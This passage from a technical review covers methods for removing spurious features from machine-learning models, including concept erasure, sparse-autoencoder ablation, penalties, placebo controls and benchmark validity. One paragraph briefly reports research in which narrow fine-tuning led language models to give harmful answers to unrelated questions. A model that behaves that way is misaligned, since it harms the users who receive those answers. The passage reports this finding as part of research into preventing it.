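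Looking for the spurious feature's directions within each class doesn't help if a network stores that feature and the one it needs for the task along the same direction. This may have happened in an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues on predicting the sentiment of tweets, where the spurious feature was whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English. They searched within each sentiment class, but accuracy still fell sharply when dialect and sentiment were strongly correlated.

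| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

With no correlation (the first row), the classifier could reach about 75% accuracy without using dialect. If erasure had removed only the shortcut, accuracy in the last row should also have been near 75%, but it was eight points lower. Erasure may not have caused the whole gap, because the network's hidden layer was trained on the correlated tweets and may have learned less about sentiment from them.

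Another response is to use an eraser that preserves information about the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced one called SPLICE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It removes the same direction as LEACE but keeps the covariance between the representation and the occupation label unchanged. They varied how strongly gender predicted whether a biography was a professor's in the training data, then tested on data with no such correlation. As the training correlation grew, SPLICE came to outperform LEACE in both average and worst-group accuracy.

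But Holstege and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears if the final classifier is retrained with no penalty on large weights, because any two erasers that remove the same direction then lead to identical predictions. SPLICE can make the remaining information easier for a penalised classifier to use, but it can't restore what was lost.

The choice of eraser matters more when the language model isn't retrained. The researchers measured how Llama 3 8B chose between "he" and "she" after a sentence about someone's job. A one-unit rise in a job's male stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98 before erasure and by less than 1 after it, whichever eraser they used. A one-unit rise in the factual score, which separates "waiter" from "waitress", multiplied the odds by 19.0 before erasure, 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLICE. On Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised that multiplier from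 15.7 to 24.3.

### Letting people choose what to remove

If every surgeon were a man and every nurse a woman, the surviving number in the example would be zero for both occupations, apart from noise, so erasure based on gender labels would leave nothing to learn from. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied this case using a training set of only male professors and female nurses. Their method, SHIFT, uses human judgement instead of gender labels.

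It relies on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a certain kind of word. The method has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier for the two professions on the representations of a language model, here the very small Pythia-70M.
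2. Estimate which dictionary features affect the classifier's output most. There were 67.
3. Read examples of text that activate each feature, and judge whether it bears on the profession. The researchers rejected 55, including features that promote words associated with women.
4. Set the rejected features to zero (ablation).
5. If desired, retrain on the same confounded biographies with those features still at zero.

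They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column below shows how often the predictions matched gender instead of profession, where 50% means the predictions were unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
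| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining added no new information about which feature was spurious, but it raised accuracy to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. So ablation had left the information about profession largely intact, and the old classifier had been relying on the removed features. Choosing which features to ablate by human judgement also worked better than choosing them automatically. When Marks and colleagues used labelled balanced data to find the 55 features that most affected gender predictions, profession accuracy after ablation was again 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%.

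This case was easy in some respects. It involved only two professions, and 67 features are few enough for a person to read through. The language model had also learned its features from general text, so the confounded biographies could not erase the ones that distinguish a professor from a nurse.

A network trained on confounded data throughout can lose core features, and erasing the spurious feature afterwards cannot restore them. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of image networks side by side, varying which blocks of layers were trained on clean data and which on data with a shortcut. No single block accounted for the shortcut. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers by losing core features that were useful on clean data.

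That is a reason to remove the unwanted feature during training. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They found directions for unwanted concepts inside a model and projected them out throughout fine-tuning, without changing the training data. One of their three tasks used narrow training that makes models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method cut such answers about tenfold without lowering performance on the training task.

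Without any such intervention, a model tends to rely on the more prominent of two perfectly correlated features. In experiments from 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to tell Spanish code from English prose. When given English code or Spanish prose, it classified the text by language. The researchers fitted a single strength score to each of 37 features. These scores predicted which of two features the fine-tuned model would follow in 92% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Language was among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it, but had little effect on linear classifiers trained on the model's internal numbers.

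### Penalties that also suppress core features

A less drastic alternative to erasing features is to keep them all and penalise the weights on those that might be shortcuts. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied this approach when some features are known to be core and are left unpenalised. The penalty applies to the remaining features, which are a mixture of shortcuts and core features that haven't been identified.

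In a linear model, the penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with the known core features, because the model could use those instead, but failed when the shortcut was correlated with unidentified core features. For example, suppose the label is u₁ + u₂, where both are unidentified core features, and the shortcut s is almost exactly equal to u₁ + u₂ in the training data. The model can fit the data by giving s a weight of c and each core feature a weight of 1 − c.

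A penalty on the sum of absolute weights favours c = 1, where the model uses only the shortcut, because one weight of 1 is penalised less than two. A penalty on the sum of squares favours c = 2/3, so the model uses all three features but relies most on the shortcut. With no penalty and enough data, the model would have learned from the tiny differences between s and u₁ + u₂ to give s no weight.

The example contradicts the paper's proposition that a squared penalty never increases the weight on a shortcut. Such a penalty shrinks the weights as a whole, but individual weights can grow. In Hong and colleagues' own simulation, the squared penalty increased reliance on a shortcut correlated with unidentified core features.

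The only penalty that succeeded there was scaled to each feature's estimated causal effect on the label. The researchers had set that effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so they had essentially specified which feature to remove.

Results on real data depended on the dataset. On coloured digits, a suitable penalty greatly reduced reliance on colour and improved accuracy when the colours were reversed. On MultiNLI, where negation words were the shortcut, penalties strong enough to suppress the shortcut also made predictions worse. In a simulated task, the penalties worked for a linear model but failed for a neural network, whose later layers can undo the shrinking of weights in the first layer.

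## How experiments tell the explanations apart

When removing a spurious feature lowers a model's accuracy, the size of the loss does not show its cause. Experiments can help identify the cause because the explanations lead to different predictions. The remedy depends on the cause. More data will help if the loss comes from limited data, and more careful editing will help if the edits damaged the inputs, but neither will help if the core features contain too little information.

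| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Core features are noisy or incomplete | The gap between the full and core models remains even with unlimited data | Train both models on larger and larger datasets |
| Inductive bias, with limited data | The gap shrinks as the data grow | Train both models on larger and larger datasets |
| Removal damages core features | The loss disappears when researchers can delete the feature cleanly | Add an artificial feature to clean inputs, so that an undamaged version exists |
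| Edits lack variety | More edits of the same kind do not help, but new kinds do | Fix the number of examples and vary the kinds of edit |
| The edit disturbs the input | A placebo edit, which alters the input but keeps the correlation, costs as much | Train on placebo edits |
| The training set is smaller | A random subset of the same size does as badly | Train on a random subset |

Boland and colleagues used the artificial-feature design, adding artefacts to medical images. Joshi and He varied the kinds of edit but kept the number of sentence pairs the same. Le Bras and colleagues compared a filtered third of their data with a random third.

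Several explanations can be true at once. Suppose that the full model beats the core model by 6 percentage points with 1,000 training examples, 4 points with 4,000 and 3 points with 16,000. The gap fell by 2 points and then by 1. If the falls keep halving, the gap will settle at 2 points, so limited data caused 4 of the original 6 points and noisy core features caused the other 2. Separating the two causes this way requires more than one training-set size. *A Finegrained Analysis on Distribution Shift* treats dataset size and label noise as separate conditions alongside spurious correlation. Varying label noise is useful because it makes even a perfectly visible core feature an unreliable predictor of the label.

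A gap that persists however much data is added may arise because the network is too small to recognise the core features, rather than because information is missing. Training a different kind of model on the same edited data can help distinguish the two. If that model matches the accuracy reached with the shortcut, the remaining features must contain enough information.

Inductive bias can have more than one source. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* distinguishes a geometric cause of shortcut use, the position of the max-margin boundary, from a statistical cause, how often the shortcut feature agrees with the label. Duplicating examples that fit the correlation makes the feature agree with the label more often without moving the boundary, so any resulting increase in reliance on the feature must be statistical.

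### Masked inputs

Researchers often hide part of an image by painting it black, which can lower accuracy even if that part contained nothing useful. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacked-out pixels push a network's predictions towards unrelated classes and interfere with its use of the rest of the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which a network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after black squares covered parts of it. Vision transformers process an image as separate patches, so a researcher can leave patches out instead of painting over them, which greatly reduces the problem.

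Another solution is to retrain the model on masked examples so that it is familiar with them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this procedure, called remove and retrain. It ranks input features by estimated importance, removes the highest-ranked ones from every example, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. The researchers trained each version five times to allow for random variation. In a test on artificial data, they removed uninformative features first, and accuracy after retraining stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

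Retraining makes it harder to see what the original model used. If two features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. An unchanged score therefore shows that a model can be equally accurate without the feature, but the original model may still have relied on it. Such redundancy can be extensive. When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied the procedure to CIFAR-10, accuracy under three of the ranking methods held until 70% of the pixels were removed.

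A retrained model can also learn from the mask. Filling an area with a fixed colour may not remove the information, because the outline of the filled area remains. This is probably how Xiao and colleagues' network learned to use object size from black backgrounds.

Three scores are therefore worth measuring. The original model's accuracy on masked inputs depends on both how much it relies on the feature and how unfamiliar the mask is. The retrained model's accuracy on masked inputs shows how much usable information is left, including any in the mask. The retrained model's accuracy on unmasked inputs shows whether it would work in practice.

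### Placebo edits

A placebo edit should resemble the real edit as closely as possible while leaving the correlation intact. For a bird on water, this could mean replacing the water with different water. Xiao and colleagues came close to this with same-class backgrounds, which accounted for most of the accuracy lost on ordinary photographs.

Small changes such as mirroring or cropping are poor controls for replacing an image's background. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi first used such changes as the comparison when testing for shortcuts. The test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as a swap between two backgrounds of the same type. It had compared images on which the network was very confident with images that were difficult for it, and any large edit tends to move such extreme scores. When Alavi used placebo edits as the comparison, there were no false alarms and the confirmed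 shortcuts stayed the same. Alavi made this correction after seeing the problem, so it needs a new test.

Experiments also need a control for the effect of retraining itself. On CelebA, retraining the last layer on generated edits lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.0 points, but the same retraining without edits lowered it by 1.3 points, so most of the drop did not come from the edits. On the bird photographs with watermarks, randomly chosen edits raised worst-group accuracy to 76.3%, achieving almost a third of the improvement from the edits that PEEL selected. This part of the improvement did not require identifying the shortcuts, although the random edits came from a library that contained the right ones.

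### Hidden fields in network traffic

*Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of hiding the same features in encrypted internet traffic. The task is to work out which app, online activity or type of malware produced a series of packets. Encryption hides the contents, but the headers still show details such as addresses and timings. Some of these details predict the label only because of how researchers collected the data. For example, an app may always contact the same address in one dataset and a different address elsewhere.

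The researchers replaced suspect fields with zeros or random values. They trained a decision tree and NetMamba, a pretrained neural network, on six datasets. The table shows accuracy on one of them, which contains traffic that 30 apps sent through a virtual private network.

| Fields hidden | NetMamba, zeros | NetMamba, random | Decision tree, zeros | Decision tree, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
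| None | 96.2% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Addresses and ports | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| Server name | 97.8% | 91.4% | 96.0% | 94.2% |
| Sequence numbers | 85.7% | 85.3% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

Hiding addresses and ports lowered accuracy for both models on all six datasets, by an average of 3.8 points with zeros and 5.1 points with random values. Random values hide no more information than zeros do, so the extra loss probably comes from the noise they add. The disturbance explanation predicts this pattern.

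Hiding the sequence numbers tests the noisy-core explanation. When they were hidden, NetMamba lost more than 10 points but the decision tree lost only about one. The other fields must therefore have contained nearly enough information to identify the app, and NetMamba failed to use it, possibly because it was pretrained on unaltered packets.

Removing the server name raised accuracy in 8 of Wang and colleagues' 24 comparisons, although they describe a consistent drop. Many of these rises may be noise. The dataset in the table has only about 150 test examples per run, so even an average over three runs has a sampling error of almost two points, and the paper gives no error bars.

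The training and test examples came from the same datasets, so the results cannot show whether hiding a field helps on data from other sources. One dataset contains traffic from the same apps on a fast network and on a slow, unreliable one, and one header field had very different values on the two networks. Training on one network and testing on the other would have been more informative.

### Test sets that favour the shortcut

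Removing a spurious feature can look like a mistake even when the test data is out-of-distribution. The table extends the first worked example, with bird shapes and backgrounds, by adding a model that uses one of the two features at random for each image.

| Model follows | Background agrees 90% (training source) | Background agrees 85% | Background agrees 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 80% | 80% | 80% |
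| Either, at random | 85% | 82.5% | 70% |
| Background | 90% | 85% | 60% |

The correlation is weaker in both new test sets. Models that use the background more are still more accurate at 85% agreement, but less accurate at 60%. The result at 85% is an example of what researchers call accuracy on the line, where models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy.

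*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets it examined. It argues that these datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations because their distribution shifts do not make the shortcut harmful. This would explain why standard training so often performs best. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.) says that a suitable test needs a correlation that reverses or becomes much weaker.

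If the test data resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, they measure its future accuracy correctly, and a shortcut that still works in those conditions is worth keeping. But they don't measure how much the model relies on the shortcut. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found cases in question answering where out-of-distribution scores were largely unrelated to shortcut use. Testing directly for each known shortcut avoids this problem.

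Averages can also hide the harm. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models on each of several datasets. They searched the out-of-distribution data for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on patients with conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, among others.

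The researchers chose the subset for its negative correlation, so some of that correlation could be due to chance. To guard against this, they measured it on models that the search had not used. The images that models most often misclassified showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. However, the method does not identify the responsible feature, and on PACS it found a clearly negative correlation in only about 6% of the images.

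### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 training methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They propose three conditions for a valid benchmark: standard training does much worse on some groups than on others, different methods get different scores, and the ranking of methods resembles the rankings on similar benchmarks.

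To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log [ P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | standard model) ]

Each P is the probability that a model assigns to the correct labels of the worst test group. K is high when reweighting, which gives small groups more weight in training, makes those labels much more probable. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues showed that reweighting can fail for large models, so a low K might only mean that reweighting did not work. However, Bell and colleagues got almost the same values with a method that focuses on the worst-performing group.

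A benchmark based on Xiao and colleagues' background data met none of the conditions, and MultiNLI failed the test of agreement with similar benchmarks. That failure is a reason to be cautious about ranking methods by their MultiNLI scores, but it does not invalidate a controlled comparison within the dataset.

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method by its results on the valid benchmark with the closest K, though K is a rough guide at best. On five of eight datasets, this did at least as well as choosing by average results, but on MetaShift it was almost 8 points worse than averaging over the valid benchmarks.

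### Choosing which model to report

Researchers usually train many versions of a model and report the one that does best on validation data. Suppose one version has an average accuracy of 97% and a worst-group accuracy of 60%, and a version from earlier in the same training run has 94% and 80%. A researcher who looks only at average accuracy will pick the later version, but one who has group labels can pick the earlier version and raise worst-group accuracy by 20 points without changing the training method.

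This matters most for methods that supposedly need no group labels, because many of them don't use the labels in training but depend on them for choosing settings. In the study of simple data balancing, results fell by about 10 points on average without group labels for validation. Bell and colleagues' comparison also selects models by worst-group validation accuracy, so anyone without those labels may not be able to match its scores. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose the model. Alavi avoided the choice by using the last training epoch for every method.

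Small validation groups inflate measured accuracy further. If 20 versions of a model all have a true worst-group accuracy of 80% and the validation set has 100 images from that group, the best version will score about 87% by luck. A separate test set removes this error but not the advantage of having used group labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) also recommends testing on data from several sources. It recommends either training from scratch or pretraining without labels, because standard pretraining may already have given the model information about the test data.

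### What a study should report

A study that claims removal helps or hurts should report at least the following:

1. A control with the same number of training examples, chosen at random or left unedited.
2. A placebo edit made with the same tools, and the share of real edits that actually changed the feature.
3. Accuracy for every group, since an average or a worst-group score can hide losses elsewhere.
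4. Results from several random seeds, covering the whole procedure. When Alavi repeated the automatic search for shortcuts on UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%.
5. Tests in which the correlation is the same as in training, absent, and reversed.

As with the coloured digits, the conclusion can depend on which of these tests a study uses. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), raising the share of white trucks in the training images from 75% to 90% improved truck detection by 4.2% on similarly biased images but lowered it by 21% on unbiased ones.

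The three tests also provide a check on the test data. If only the feature's agreement with the label changes, from 98% to 50% to 2%, accuracy at 50% must be exactly halfway between the other two scores. A score far from halfway means that something else about the test data has changed too. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with 98% agreement in training, a standard model scored about 99% on the training examples and 14% when the correlation reversed, so the halfway point would be about 57%.
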